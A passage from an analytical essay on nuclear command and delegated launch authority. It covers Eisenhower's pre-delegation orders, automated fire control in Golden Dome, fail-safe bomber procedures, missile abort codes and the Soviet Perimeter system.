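| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Yes, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Yes, on the same condition | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US has taken place | Only after every effort to contact him | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Only after every effort that did not endanger his command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

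The rules were loosest for defence. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was a "very much less serious matter" if it would hit only military forces.

A commander cut off from Washington also needed a way to know that an attack had happened. Strategic Air Command's instructions required him to authenticate the attack through procedures that the president had approved. The Atlantic commander's instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told him to use all available means to find out. But one sentence allowed him to assume an attack on the United States once he had established that communications were impossible. Censors have removed most of the surrounding text, which may contain further checks. In the text that remains, silence counts as evidence of an enemy, as it did under the Patriot criteria when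 the Tornado failed to answer.

### The response that Johnson changed

The instructions named the enemy as the "Sino-Soviet bloc". In March 1964 General Andrew Goodpaster, the director of the Joint Staff, clarified that this meant every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, but not Yugoslavia. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that the main war plan of the time was more flexible, because it let a president spare China or certain countries in Eastern Europe. If the president was dead, his commanders had orders to attack every country in the bloc, no matter which had struck first. Bundy's summary that September mentioned only the Soviet Union as a target for retaliation, so Johnson may not have understood how many countries his own instructions covered.

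On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers spent a few minutes of a meeting on Vietnam recommending changes to the existing orders. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting With the President* (1968), Clark Clifford, the Secretary of Defense, said they called for a full nuclear response against both countries, and that a nuclear response to a conventional attack was "now in the plan". He proposed limiting the response to one country and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the change the next day.

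The episode shows that pre-delegated authority, though easy to change, is hard to change in time. A president could rewrite the instructions on any ordinary day, but in the emergency they were written for he would be dead or out of reach, and commanders would have only the last version he had signed. Yet the orders had lagged behind the war plan for about six years, and few people knew enough to object. Burr (2012) notes in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that even top secret studies of weaknesses in the command system could not discuss the advance authorisations.

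Secrecy also kept voters from holding the president responsible for delegating authority to use nuclear weapons. In September 1964, during an election campaign, Johnson said publicly that he alone controlled their use. Bundy warned him that this claim was open "to the charge of deception" and advised him to admit that instructions existed for special contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the record.

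Nobody outside government knows whether any of this delegated authority survives. The 1998 Los Angeles Times report *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements did. Burr wrote in 2012 that plans to protect the line of succession might have replaced it, but that the public record did not show whether they had. The Soviet Union, which also feared losing its leaders, built Perimeter, a partly automatic launch system.

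### Interceptors for a few missiles

The United States retired its last nuclear air-defence weapons in 1986. It now relies on 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles. The interceptors carry no explosive and destroy a warhead by colliding with it in space. Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2026 that this single layer was meant for a small attack from North Korea and had very little capability against any other attack (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

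The head of US Northern Command (NORTHCOM), which defends the homeland, holds engagement authority, the right to order a defensive weapon to fire at a particular target. The same officer commands NORAD and so also assesses for the president whether North America is under attack. The rules on when he may delegate engagement authority, or must consult someone first, are secret.

A crew of five National Guard soldiers operates the system. Fire-control software works out which warheads the interceptors can reach and proposes a plan. The crew checks the plan against the rules and the sensor data, can change it, and fires once it has authority. A missile from North Korea takes around half an hour to arrive, which leaves several minutes to talk with the commander. The soldiers mostly decide whether the plan makes sense and how to divide the interceptors if too many warheads come.

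Planners settle beforehand how many interceptors to fire at each warhead. The number is secret, though analysts often assume about four. The interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their flight tests, so suppose each has a 55 per cent chance. If *n* interceptors succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is

P(hit) = 1 − 0.45ⁿ

One interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead, two have 80 and four have 96, but at four per warhead the whole force can engage only 11 warheads. The formula assumes that interceptors fail independently of one another, just as the figures for two agreeing sensors assumed independence. If one attack in ten included decoys that fooled every interceptor, four shots would have an 86 per cent chance and no number of shots could have more than 90. A crew facing 15 warheads would have to depart from the planned four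 shots per warhead or leave some warheads alone, and it would help if someone had decided in peacetime which to do.

### Intercepting a missile while its engine burns

A missile is easiest to find and destroy during the boost phase, while its engine is burning, because it is hot and has not yet released warheads or decoys. The main difficulty is time. As an illustration, suppose satellites detect the plume 45 seconds after ignition, when the missile has cleared the clouds, and software needs another 20 seconds of tracking to aim. An interceptor in orbit then flies towards the missile at an average of 5 km per second. The table shows how long that leaves for a decision.

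| Type of missile | Engine burns for | Interceptor 300 km away | 450 km away | 600 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel | 240 seconds | 115 seconds | 85 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Solid fuel | 180 seconds | 55 seconds | 25 seconds | 5 seconds too late |
| Fast-burning solid fuel | 120 seconds | 5 seconds too late | 35 seconds too late | 65 seconds too late |

These are upper limits, because the interceptor has to hit before the engine stops, and a missile struck in its last few seconds of thrust may still travel most of the way to its target. Nobody could convene even the shortest warning conference in 25 seconds.

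Waiting for human approval also reduces the area each interceptor can cover. Against an ordinary solid-fuel missile, an interceptor that fires as soon as it has a track can reach 575 km. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the reach falls to 425 km and the area covered falls by almost half, so planners would need roughly 1.8 times as many interceptors in orbit for the same coverage. A one-minute delay would require about 4.4 times as many as firing immediately. Human approval is therefore possible in principle for some missiles, but the extra interceptors have a cost that a budget office can calculate, and officials will decide whether to pay for them years before any launch.

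The alternative is a rule that fires on its own. It would have to work without knowing where the missile is going, because that depends on when the engine stops and how the missile steers until then. A rocket carrying a satellite can look much the same. Suppose that one launch in 10,000 from some country is an attack, and that letting a warhead through is 100 times worse than shooting down a peaceful rocket. The formula for alarm thresholds then requires evidence about 100 times more likely in an attack than in a peaceful launch. A hot plume is about equally likely in either case, since both kinds of rocket produce one. Nearly all the evidence has to come from information people can enter in advance, such as the locations of missile silos and the dates of announced space launches.

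Leaders could keep such a rule switched off in normal times and activate it in a crisis, much as an Aegis crew activates a doctrine setting. Someone who knew the political situation would have made a real decision, although not about the particular missile. But a rule that is off in calm periods offers no protection from a surprise attack.

### Who should fire in Golden Dome

These calculations became a practical matter in January 2025, when President Trump ordered what is now called Golden Dome, a plan to defend the whole country with layers of sensors and interceptors on the ground and in orbit. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, aims for a first operational capability by the summer of 2028. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (Guetlein, 2026) estimates the cost through 2035 at about $185 billion.

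Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argues that Golden Dome's command and control must make decisions without human input when hypersonic weapons or large numbers of missiles are incoming, because the timelines are so short (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

Others would keep people in a supervisory role. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, on moving the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'". Software would recommend intercepts, and the number of people needed would fall from a dozen to "two men in a can". Wald was not speaking for the government. Official slides obtained by Defense One mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what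 it would mean in practice. Guetlein told senators that the system would use automation and artificial intelligence to get a better fire-control solution. He did not say in his written statement whether software could fire without a person's approval.

Daniel Karbler, a retired lieutenant general who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, stressed authority more than software. In *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a panel discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he wanted policymakers to push authority down to the lowest possible level, because warning can be poor and a crew may have to shoot at once. He was mainly discussing a recent incursion by drones or balloons over El Paso, Texas. His point is sensible for drones, but the Patriot cases show that a low-level crew with authority and little information may do no better than an automatic system.

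Porter's argument is hard to rebut for the boost phase, where the table gives a supervisor less than two minutes and sometimes no time at all. Two operators watching dozens of simultaneous engagements would also fit Hawley's description of a system that is automatic in all but name. But Porter's conclusion does not follow for all of Golden Dome. A missile that allows 25 seconds for a decision during its boost phase then coasts through space for perhaps 20 minutes, which gives a commander time to consider firing ground-based interceptors. Labelling the whole system "in the loop" or "on the loop" obscures this difference. It would be more useful to decide the form of human control separately for each layer, and to require a reason wherever software receives authority that a person would have had time to use.

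### Engineering choices as decisions about authority

*Decisions without deciders*, an essay in The Space Review on automation in military space systems, makes the broader claim that "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis". It focuses less on the decision to fire than on the settings around it, such as whose data gets priority on a crowded network, when imagery goes out, and which weapon the software recommends for which target. Each setting looks like ordinary engineering, but under pressure they together determine what a country can defend. American policy on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the essay argues that it does not cover these allocation decisions.

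Melissa Dalton, a former assistant secretary of defense, told the CSIS panel that officials had to decide early which places Golden Dome would protect, and how well, because the technical design would depend on those choices. The Army ranks sites by how critical and vulnerable they are, how quickly they could recover, and how likely an enemy is to attack them. Karbler joked that politics should be another criterion. Once software assigns interceptors according to such a ranking, a city's rank may affect its defence during an attack more than anything an officer does.

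The essay proposes that the Pentagon write three requirements into its contracts and agreements:

- A system that allocates defences must keep a record of what it detected and with what confidence, the options it considered and their scores, the version of the model in use, and the authority behind the action.
- Commercial satellite operators must accept priority rules negotiated in peacetime.
- A named official must be able to order an allocation, override it and answer for it.

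The writer thinks the Pentagon could impose these requirements now, and more cheaply than after the system is in service. The records would help an inquiry like those that followed the Patriot shootings. Knowing the model's version would matter particularly if engineers kept retraining it. But a record of scores shows which options a learned model scored highest, not why, and it cannot stop a wrong shot. The third requirement is the most demanding. An official can answer for an allocation made in half a second only if he or she approved the rule and understood what it would do, and Aegis crews found it difficult to understand what their own rules would do.

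### Is defence a safe place to delegate?

Eisenhower's reasoning is still persuasive, because a mistaken interceptor launch does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, and the threshold formula justifies firing on weaker evidence when a mistake would do less harm. Missile defence could also protect human control over the decision to retaliate. Karbler imagines an adversary firing a single missile at the United States to test its resolve. A president who expects to stop that missile has less reason to rush a response. Guetlein makes the same case when he promises that the system will "expand decision space". This benefit is plausible against one or a few missiles, but small against a Russian attack with hundreds of warheads, the kind of attack that creates the pressure to launch on warning.

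But defensive weapons under broad rules destroyed Iran Air 655 and the Tornado, and the danger grows when the target is another country's rocket. If the countries that Golden Dome watched made 100 peaceful launches a year and one in 1,000 met the firing rule, the system would destroy a peaceful rocket about once a decade. Some rockets carry astronauts. The country that lost one would have minutes to judge whether the loss was an accident or the start of a war, and orbital interceptors that can hit a rising rocket might also be able to hit that country's satellites. According to an article in The Space Review, other countries already find such dual-use systems ambiguous, and automatic firing would leave them guessing at the reasons for a decision that the Americans themselves might struggle to reconstruct.

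Even a correct interception could alarm Russia or China. A ground-based interceptor is a three-stage rocket, and one launched from Alaska at a North Korean missile would climb westward, in their general direction. In 1995, Russian officers spent about ten minutes assessing a single research rocket from Norway. They would probably be less willing to wait if several rockets left an American military base during a crisis.

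The nuclear air-defence weapons of the 1950s posed the same type of hazard, which their advocates seem not to have considered. Under the 1964 instructions, one condition for retaliating without the president was confirmation that a nuclear weapon had exploded on American territory. An American warhead exploding over the coast to stop a bomber might have confused a distant commander who had lost contact with Washington and was trying to find out whether that condition had been met.

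Today's ground-based interceptors depend on the infrared satellites and early-warning radars that also feed nuclear warning, so a fault or natural effect that creates a false missile in those sensors could trigger both systems. Officers in a warning conference might then take the news that interceptors had fired as confirmation of an attack, although the interceptors had reacted to the same false data. The head of NORAD and NORTHCOM, who is responsible for judging both whether an attack is real and whether to fire the interceptors, would be under pressure to make the two judgements together. Designers could reduce the risk of counting the same evidence twice by including in every report of an interceptor launch the sensors that prompted it. It would be harder to remove an enemy's incentive to attack the sensors. A country that wanted only to get a few missiles past the defence would have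 good reason to blind the radars first, and the United States would then lose part of its nuclear warning when it most needed to know how large the attack was.

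## Bombers that can be recalled

Eisenhower's advance permissions let commanders fire in emergencies when nobody could reach the president. In 1958 he approved the opposite default for bombers, whose crews could take off on an uncertain warning but had to turn back unless they received an attack order in flight.

### The fail-safe point

The Soviet Union announced its first test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Strategic Air Command (SAC) then began cutting the time its bombers needed to take off, according to Time's *Fail Safe*. In October 1957 the head of SAC complained that he might wait two hours for a decision to use his weapons, or even to launch the bombers "on a recall basis". He wanted the force to react almost automatically.

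The Air Force's solution was to separate taking off from attacking. Its chief of staff described the procedure in March 1958, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gave the public a similar account. The procedure had four steps.

1. On a warning, SAC sent a coded launch order to some or all of its roughly 70 bases.
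2. Crews took off and flew towards their targets by way of a "fail-safe" point, which differed from mission to mission.
3. Crews who had received no further order by that point turned round and flew home.
4. Crews who did receive an order to go on had to check it before they obeyed. On bombers already flying on alert, two crewmen as well as the pilot had to authenticate the code, according to Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*.

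Engineers call a device fail-safe if it goes into a safe state when something breaks, like the "dead man's throttle" that stops a train when the driver lets go. Within months, officials had renamed the bombers' fail-safe procedure "Positive Control", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

The most important choice was that a crew that heard nothing would turn back. This protected against a false alarm, because nobody would send the second order, and against a broken radio. The drawback was that some crews might miss the order in a real war. In tests the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft, so about five in every 100 would have gone home when they should have attacked. An enemy who could jam the radios would have stopped more. The Air Force accepted the 5 per cent loss and expected better equipment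 to remove most of it.

Nothing on the aircraft enforced the rule. Burr (2010) quotes the memoir of Major Don Clawson, a former Air Force pilot, who wrote that no electronic lock stopped a B-52 crew from arming and dropping its bombs, and who was amazed in hindsight at the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force made a film about positive control, apparently to answer the novel *Fail-Safe* and the film *Dr. Strangelove*, but it did not mention this weakness. The procedure protected against mistakes and lost messages, but only training and discipline guarded against a crew that meant to attack.

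### When to act on a doubtful warning

The trade-off behind alarm thresholds also applies once an alarm has come, and it shows why recall matters so much. Let *q* be the probability that a warning is true, *L* the loss if the enemy destroys the forces on the ground, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Leaders who wait face an expected loss of *qL*, and leaders who act face an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*C*. Acting pays when

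qL > (1 − q)C

*L* covers only the extra harm of having kept the forces on the ground. It does not include the people whom the incoming warheads would kill, because launching bombers or missiles does not stop those warheads. If *q* is 1 per cent, as it is for a single alarm in the calm-period example, *L* must be more than 99 times *C*.

The rule can also be written as *q* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*), which gives the lowest probability at which acting makes sense. The costs in the table are illustrative.

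| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Acting pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers take off and return | *L* ÷ 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Bombers take off and return, at a higher cost | *L* ÷ 99 | 1% |
| An action as costly as losing the forces | *L* | 50% |
| Missiles leave and cannot return | 100 × *L* | 99% |

Because bombers can be recalled, launching them on a false alarm uses fuel, wears the aircraft and carries some risk of accidents rather than starting a nuclear war, so leaders can reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

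The Air Force's chief of staff made the same argument without mathematics. He expected the new warning radars to pick up false targets, and two years later the radar at Thule did so when it detected the Moon. Nobody would want to launch missiles on such a warning, he wrote, since they "could not be turned back". He exaggerated when he said bombers could be launched "without the slightest risk".

Today's missiles cannot be recalled either, and they carry no self-destruct mechanism, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). Planners valued the ability to recall bombers even when they delegated authority. Instructions published by the Office of the Historian required the Atlantic commander, if he retaliated without the president, to tell his manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached the target area.

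### Destroying a missile in flight

Explosives that can be set off by radio could give missiles a partial substitute for recall. Missiles on test flights usually carry them so that a safety officer can destroy a missile that strays. SAC refused to fit them to operational missiles because the Soviet Union might learn to set them all off. General Thomas Power, who led SAC in the late 1950s and early 1960s, warned that enemy agents could "dud" the weapons. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes both points from the journalist Eric Schlosser.

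Frankel (1990), a physicist, gives the most detailed answer to this objection in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident, but that the United States had never deployed a means of doing so. In his design, satellites would relay a random number to the missile, which would destroy itself if the number matched one stored on board.

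A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 tries would have a one in 43 million chance of guessing it. Frankel would also change the codes often, encrypt them in transit and split them between several centres, but he admits that no one can eliminate the risk of espionage. He therefore adds a second code, which would permanently switch off the self-destruct circuit once leaders had irrevocably decided on war.

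The second code answers the objection for a deliberate war, but Frankel excludes launch on warning because leaders would want to keep the option of aborting. The circuit would therefore still work in the case where an attacking enemy had the most to gain from a stolen code.

Allen, a retired general, and Levin, who co-founded a technology company, want a one-way abort link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for America's silo-based missiles. They argue that modern cryptography has made the old fears outdated, and that technicians could load fresh codes just before launch. The missile could receive the signal for most of its flight, but not while hot gas around the re-entering warhead blocked radio waves. They concede that the scheme assumes nobody has tampered with the electronics. This is a serious assumption because a flaw in a shared chip could disable hundreds of missiles at once.

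Even with perfect secrecy, an abort signal would not give missiles the protection that bombers had, because a bomber that missed its "go" message went home, while a missile that missed the abort signal would continue to its target. If the United States launched its 400 or so silo-based missiles by mistake and the signal reached 95 per cent of them, the success rate of SAC's "go" word, about 20 would still reach their targets. At 99.9 per cent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one got through.

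| Situation | Bombers under positive control | Missiles today | Missiles with an abort signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, radio works | Turn back | Hit their targets | Destroyed if leaders find the mistake in time |
| False alarm, radio fails | Turn back | Hit their targets | Hit their targets |
| Real attack, radio fails | Turn back, which weakens retaliation | Hit their targets | Hit their targets |
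| Enemy steals the code | Enemy could only order an attack on itself | No code to steal | Enemy could destroy the missiles |

Designers could give missiles the same default as bombers by making warheads that stay inert unless a second code arrives in flight. An enemy could then keep the warheads inert by jamming that code for about 20 minutes.

The other side would also have to believe that the missiles were no longer a threat. Frankel thinks that disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method but would not convince a country watching the missile approach. He suggests exploding the warhead in space at very low yield, so that satellites could detect the X-rays. But Russian officers feared such an explosion from the Norwegian rocket in 1995, and they might well misread a signal like this, particularly if the explanation reached them late.

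Frankel argues that an abort option would make launch on warning a more believable deterrent, since leaders would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether the attack was real. He mentions the risk that a president might launch missiles as a bluff, but thinks it unlikely. The greater danger seems to be that the target country would see a provisional launch as final and might fire back within those 20 minutes. An abort signal therefore makes more sense as a last resort after an accident or an unauthorised launch than as a reason to launch sooner. According to Cole (2001), former Senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices for that purpose in 2001 and thought they would be cheaper and more effective than missile defence.

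### Palomares and Thule

Positive control still required a warning early enough for crews to take off. To protect some bombers from an attack without warning, SAC kept up to a dozen of them in the air around the clock, fully armed, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed*. Airborne alert removed the need to judge a doubtful warning before take-off, but it exposed the country to risk every day, even without an alarm.

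Officials understood from the start that the main risk was a crash, which could set off the conventional explosives in a bomb and scatter radioactive material. The first trial, called Head Start, ran from Loring Air Force Base in Maine for three months in late 1958. One B-52 had caught fire there that June, and another crashed nearby in early September. Burr reports that John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to confine the trial to Loring so that only one base would be exposed to the risk. Eisenhower did not let the bombers carry nuclear weapons until the trial had been running for about a month.

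Routine flights, code-named Chrome Dome, began in November 1961. On 16 January 1966 a B-52 left North Carolina, refuelled twice and circled near Turkey. The next day, during its third refuelling, it collided with the tanker above Palomares, Spain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* reports that more than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the clean-up, and that 26 people may have had more serious exposure to plutonium. One bomb fell into the sea, and the Navy took until April to recover it.

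The second accident happened near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the northern route took a B-52 with four thermonuclear weapons from Plattsburgh, New York, around Canada to Thule. The United States had never asked Denmark's permission to fly armed bombers over Greenland. Two of each day's flights watched the warning radar at Thule, in case an attack destroyed it before anyone could report. A nuclear explosion in a crash there could have wrecked the radar and looked like the start of an attack. The bombs' safety features made such an explosion unlikely, and none occurred in either accident, but both accidents scattered radioactive debris over an ally's territory.

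The Pentagon stopped the armed flights the day after the Thule crash. At a dozen flights a day, SAC would have flown about 27,000 over the life of Chrome Dome, so these two disasters imply a rate of roughly one per 13,500 flights. That rate would be intolerable for an airline, but SAC's planners were weighing it against the loss of the bomber force. Senior defence officials had already been trying to end the programme for several years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents "Simply a Fact of Life"* (2013). Power, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the programme's architect, had retired before either accident.

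### How a scramble looks from the other side

An enemy may also read a scramble as the start of an attack. In April 1958, weeks after the Air Force's chief of staff described the fail-safe method, the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations about flights by nuclear-armed American aircraft "in the direction of the frontiers of the Soviet Union". The complaint appears on the agenda in the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 13th year* (1958).

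Eisenhower took this danger seriously. While discussing American flights over Soviet territory that year, he said that his own advisers had urged him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving towards the United States, and that the Soviets might think the same way about American planes. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises the conversation.

Soviet fears had some basis. American planners assumed they would send the bombers first if they learned of an impending Soviet attack, and the war plan of 1960 included that option, as documents collected by the National Security Archive show. A Soviet officer who saw bombers approaching could not tell a precaution from a first strike, because the two looked the same until the fail-safe point.

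This affects the decision rule. Suppose, as in the table, that a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as losing the bombers on the ground. If one scramble in 1,000 provoked a war, that risk alone would add a tenth of *L* to *C*, and taking off would make sense only if the chance of a real attack exceeded about 9 per cent. If one in 100,000 did, the threshold would be 0.2 per cent. Nobody can measure that risk, and it probably rises in a crisis, when the alarm is also more believable.

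Bombers give the other side more time to think than missiles do, because they take hours to arrive. Planners can also choose a turning point far from the border, or send the aircraft to circle over friendly territory. Public announcements help during exercises. In October 2026, US European Command told the public to expect more bomber flights during a nuclear exercise and said the exercise was not a response to any nation, according to International Business Times UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*. In a real alarm, officials would have little time to make such a statement, and a rival would have less reason to believe it.

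A scramble also leaves the force weaker for a while. Bombers that have flown out and back need fuel, maintenance and rested crews before they can go again. An enemy could try to wear the force out with false alarms, or strike just after the bombers landed. This may be one reason SAC usually stopped short of take-off, as in June 1980, when its crews only started their engines.

### Should bombers go back on alert?

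President George H. W. Bush took U.S. bombers off alert on 27 September 1991, after 12,414 consecutive days. *It's time to put American bombers back on alert*, a 2024 opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues for returning at least part of the force to alert. It warns that the 46 nuclear-capable B-52s and 19 B-2s would be "sitting ducks" in a surprise attack because the Air Force would need days or longer to load weapons and get crews ready.

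Military leaders have several times considered putting nuclear bombers back on round-the-clock alert. In 2017 the Air Force was preparing in case it received such an order, according to Trevithick's *No, the USAF Hasn't Put its Nuclear Bombers Back on 24/7 Alert*. In 2021 the head of Strategic Command told senators that he would ask for bomber alert if the country gave up its land-based missiles. A congressional commission went further, recommending planning for continuous patrols by the new B-21 bomber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture*. If those aircraft carried nuclear weapons, the patrols would bring back the risks of Chrome Dome.

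Arms-control limits no longer apply to such plans either. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, as Gebara (2026), an Air Force general, told Congress. The Air Force is ready to make all its B-52s nuclear-capable again if leaders order it, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Congress has allowed the change but not required it.

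The strongest argument for ground alert is that it would give the president a response to warning that can be recalled. If an unexpected warning came today, no bomber would be ready to leave in time, and the only nuclear forces able to react within minutes are missiles, which nobody can recall. Bombers on ground alert would restore the recallable response that the Air Force described in 1958. But submarines now protect much of the arsenal, so losing the bombers would matter less than it would have then. Alert would also need more crews, guards, mechanics and tankers, and the Air Force has said that it could sustain even a small effort only briefly. Preparing to restore ground alert during a crisis therefore seems easier to justify than keeping it permanently, though restoring it mid-crisis could look like preparation for war.

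### How long a decision can stay open

Positive control separated the decision to launch bombers from the decision to attack, which came much later. In the plans of 1961, first-wave bombers took roughly six hours to reach the point where they had to turn back unless ordered to attack, whereas a president deciding whether to launch missiles may have less than ten minutes. In six hours, officers could check the sensors, repair a fault, telephone Moscow or see whether any warheads landed.

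The weapons a bomber carries also affect how late its attack can be called off. The B-52's only nuclear weapon is now a cruise missile, which it can release far from the target and which nobody can recall. A B-2 carrying bombs could still turn back much closer to its target. A bomber's six hours in the air do not protect the missiles in silos, which the president would still have to launch or leave at risk. But losing the silos matters less if the bombers and submarines are safe, so a recallable force reduces the pressure to fire the missiles.

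Designers can therefore leave a real choice to people acting later if the first step is reversible and doing nothing leads to a safe result. They cannot guarantee that someone will be there to make the choice. If an attack killed everyone authorized to send the "go" order, crews following the procedure would turn back.

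## Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching after a first strike

In the 1970s Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". If the leaders switched it on and then fell silent after a nuclear attack, a launch order could go out without them. This default was nearly the opposite of the one for American bomber crews, who turned back if they heard nothing.

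Podvig (2026) explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that "Dead Hand" refers to a general approach in which reserve command posts could order a launch if the leadership was lost. Perimeter was one of several communication systems that could carry the order. Most public knowledge of both comes from interviews with former officers, who contradict one another.

The officers agree that fear of an American first strike lay behind Perimeter. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said he firmly believed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s that the United States was willing and able to strike first. His interview is one of those collected for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined the conversation, recalled the American Pershing II missiles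 in Europe. They could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

Soviet leaders approved Perimeter in 1974, according to a document cited in Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. Flight tests began in 1979, and the system entered service in 1985.

### From the switch to the launch

Putting the main accounts together gives the following sequence.

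1. *Activation.* The leadership issues the preliminary command, normally after the early-warning system has detected an attack. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, calls this a "fail deadly" message and reports that it included part of the codes that lower commanders needed to launch.
2. *Evidence of an attack.* Sensors look for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
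3. *Lost contact.* Equipment checks whether the links to the General Staff still work. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, said that if they did, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would assume that the leaders were alive and shut down.
4. *The order.* If all the conditions hold, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a bunker.
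5. *Broadcast.* Command missiles, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads, take off from hardened silos and transmit launch codes as they fly over the country. The surviving silo missiles then launch without any action by their own crews.

David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the subject, described the same conditions as a checklist in an interview carried by Daily Kos (2009). Three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow checked whether the switch was on, whether all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they could launch.

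The best evidence for the last step is an exercise that American intelligence tracked on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there. That missile took off 40 minutes after the rocket. The exercise showed that the relay worked, but outsiders could not tell from it whether a person or a circuit had decided to launch.

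Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might accidentally trigger the system. Korobushin answered that the system was not switched on and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis. To illustrate how much keeping it off matters, suppose the sensors wrongly report an explosion on one day in 1,000, and the links to the General Staff are down on one day in 100. The table shows how often both would happen on the same day in an average decade without an attack.

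| | Sensor and link failures independent | One false sensor report in ten comes from an event that also cuts the links |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on for 10 days | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Always switched on | 0.04 | 0.4 |

In this example, an earthquake that both shakes the sensors and breaks the cables raises the risk about elevenfold, while keeping the system off except in a crisis cuts it by a factor of 365. But that protection depends on what officials count as a crisis. Kataev said that his department considered the early 1980s a crisis, a "pre-wartime period", and kept someone on duty every night. If the leadership had acted on that view, the switch might have stayed on for years. A crisis also makes the conditions less independent, since conventional bombing could cut the links.

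### Was it ever fully automatic?

People disagree about whether a person or an automatic system would have decided to launch Perimeter's command missiles. Nobody seriously disputes that the other missiles could then have left their silos without local crews.

| Who | What he said about the decision to launch |
|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | A system was in place that needed nobody to push a button |
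| Viktor Surikov, missile engineer, 1993 | He designed the automatic trigger, but the head of the General Staff rejected it |
| Blair, 1993 | A small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was automatic |
| Hoffman, 2009 | Duty officers decided, because Soviet leaders thought full automation too risky |
| Podvig, 2026 | Automatic operation was possible in principle, but the Soviet Union did not use it in the 1980s |

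Surikov's account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected the trigger on Korobushin's own advice, probably after becoming head of the General Staff in September 1984. Both interviews survive only as notes, and Korobushin may have confused the command missiles, which existed, with the trigger, which perhaps did not.

An internal party document from 1985 supports Surikov. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that planners had paid too little attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), Podvig's website. An official in that post is unlikely to have lobbied for a system the country already had. The document is stronger evidence than the interviews because Belyakov wrote it at the time, for colleagues, and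 had no reason to try to impress a foreign audience.

Planners had also considered a timer. Once someone had activated Perimeter, the command missiles would launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set period. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports that planners abandoned the idea because they might not be able to stop the process.

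In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter never had an automatic response, but he now accepts that the capability existed in the 1980s. The most likely explanation is that the equipment could have sent the order without the crew, but the military chose not to operate it that way. Blair's description of a "small team" also fits this explanation, though he gave the team a smaller role than Hoffman did.

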